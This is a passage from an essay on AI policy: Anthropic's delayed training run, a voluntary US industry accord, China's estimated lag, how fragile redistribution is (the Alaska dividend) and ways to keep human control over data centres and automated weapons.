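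Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues, and Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic released two new frontier models in November. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30% in six weeks, so the delay is small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence, which pushes others to race too.

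Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. American legislation has largely stalled. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects that Democrats could pass a bill after they take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

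For now, the main American agreement on AI is a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, and that they will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January. An auditor could reveal that a company was breaking its promises, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to make it stop.

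Rough estimates of China's lag in AI weaken the common objection that America can't slow down without a treaty because China would overtake it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies held back new models for longer, though they might then find more improvements themselves. Limits on computing would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it.

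Slower progress could also help workers, since wages stagnated in Korinek and Suh's simulations when automation outpaced saving. But Amodei's waiting period only limits how quickly AI can improve AI, so employers could still replace people with existing models just as fast.

### What would keep the safeguards in force?

Nearly all these remedies depend on a government to enforce them, and a government that no longer needed its people's work or taxes would have less reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution could make the problem worse, because people who once funded the state would depend on its payments, giving it leverage over them.

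Alaska shows how fragile such payments can be even in a democracy. The state has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund nearly every year since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state supreme court upheld the cut the next year. A candidate who promised larger dividends won the next governor's race, but the legislature did not restore the old formula.

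The dividend would have been harder to cut if it had been a constitutional right. That protection depends on judges enforcing the right and officials obeying the judges. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and assembly, but the government began a campaign of mass executions the following year. Constitutional protection can delay a government that mostly respects the law and give its opponents time to organise, but it can't restrain a ruler whose automated police will obey any order.

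Acting early is a better answer, because voters and workers can still bargain. The employees who signed the July letter have influence partly because their companies need them, but AI is already taking over part of their work. But governments seldom act so early. Weinzierl (2025) observes in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that major innovations in public finance, such as the modern income tax, followed large economic changes, sometimes belatedly.

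Early action helps most if it gives people assets they own, such as shares, rather than regular payments. A government can end a monthly payment by leaving it out of the budget, but to seize people's shares it would have to override their property rights. Even those rights may not last. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports that the analyst Ben Thompson doubts that property law would stay stable if AI dominated the world. He was criticising Trammell and Patel's prediction that today's richest families would end up owning nearly everything, but his doubt applies equally to ordinary citizens' shares.

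International agreements could stop countries from undercutting one another, but they would have to hold even if the strongest country left. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. Four years later, under American pressure, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make such agreements harder to enforce. Today's tax havens stay small because they have few workers, but a haven full of robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Agreements to slow AI may be easier to start, because only a few countries have the chips and companies to build the most advanced systems.

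Trammell and Patel suggest another source of leverage. People who can't contribute to production might still be able to do enough damage that others would have to listen to them. This is a dangerous basis for democracy. If everyone could cause a catastrophe and only one person in a million was willing to, that would still be about 8,000 people worldwide. The proposal is safer if it means something closer to a veto, such as a rule that the largest data centres lose their operating licences unless an elected body renews them every year.

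Human control of armed force matters more than any other reserved role, because someone would still have to shut the data centres down if their owners refused to. If many people from different parts of society had to approve the use of automated weapons, a ruler would find it harder to cancel elections or ignore the courts. Countries would probably accept this only if their rivals did too, and they would need a way to check. Checking whether a drone needs a person's order to fire would be much harder than counting missile silos by satellite, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War.
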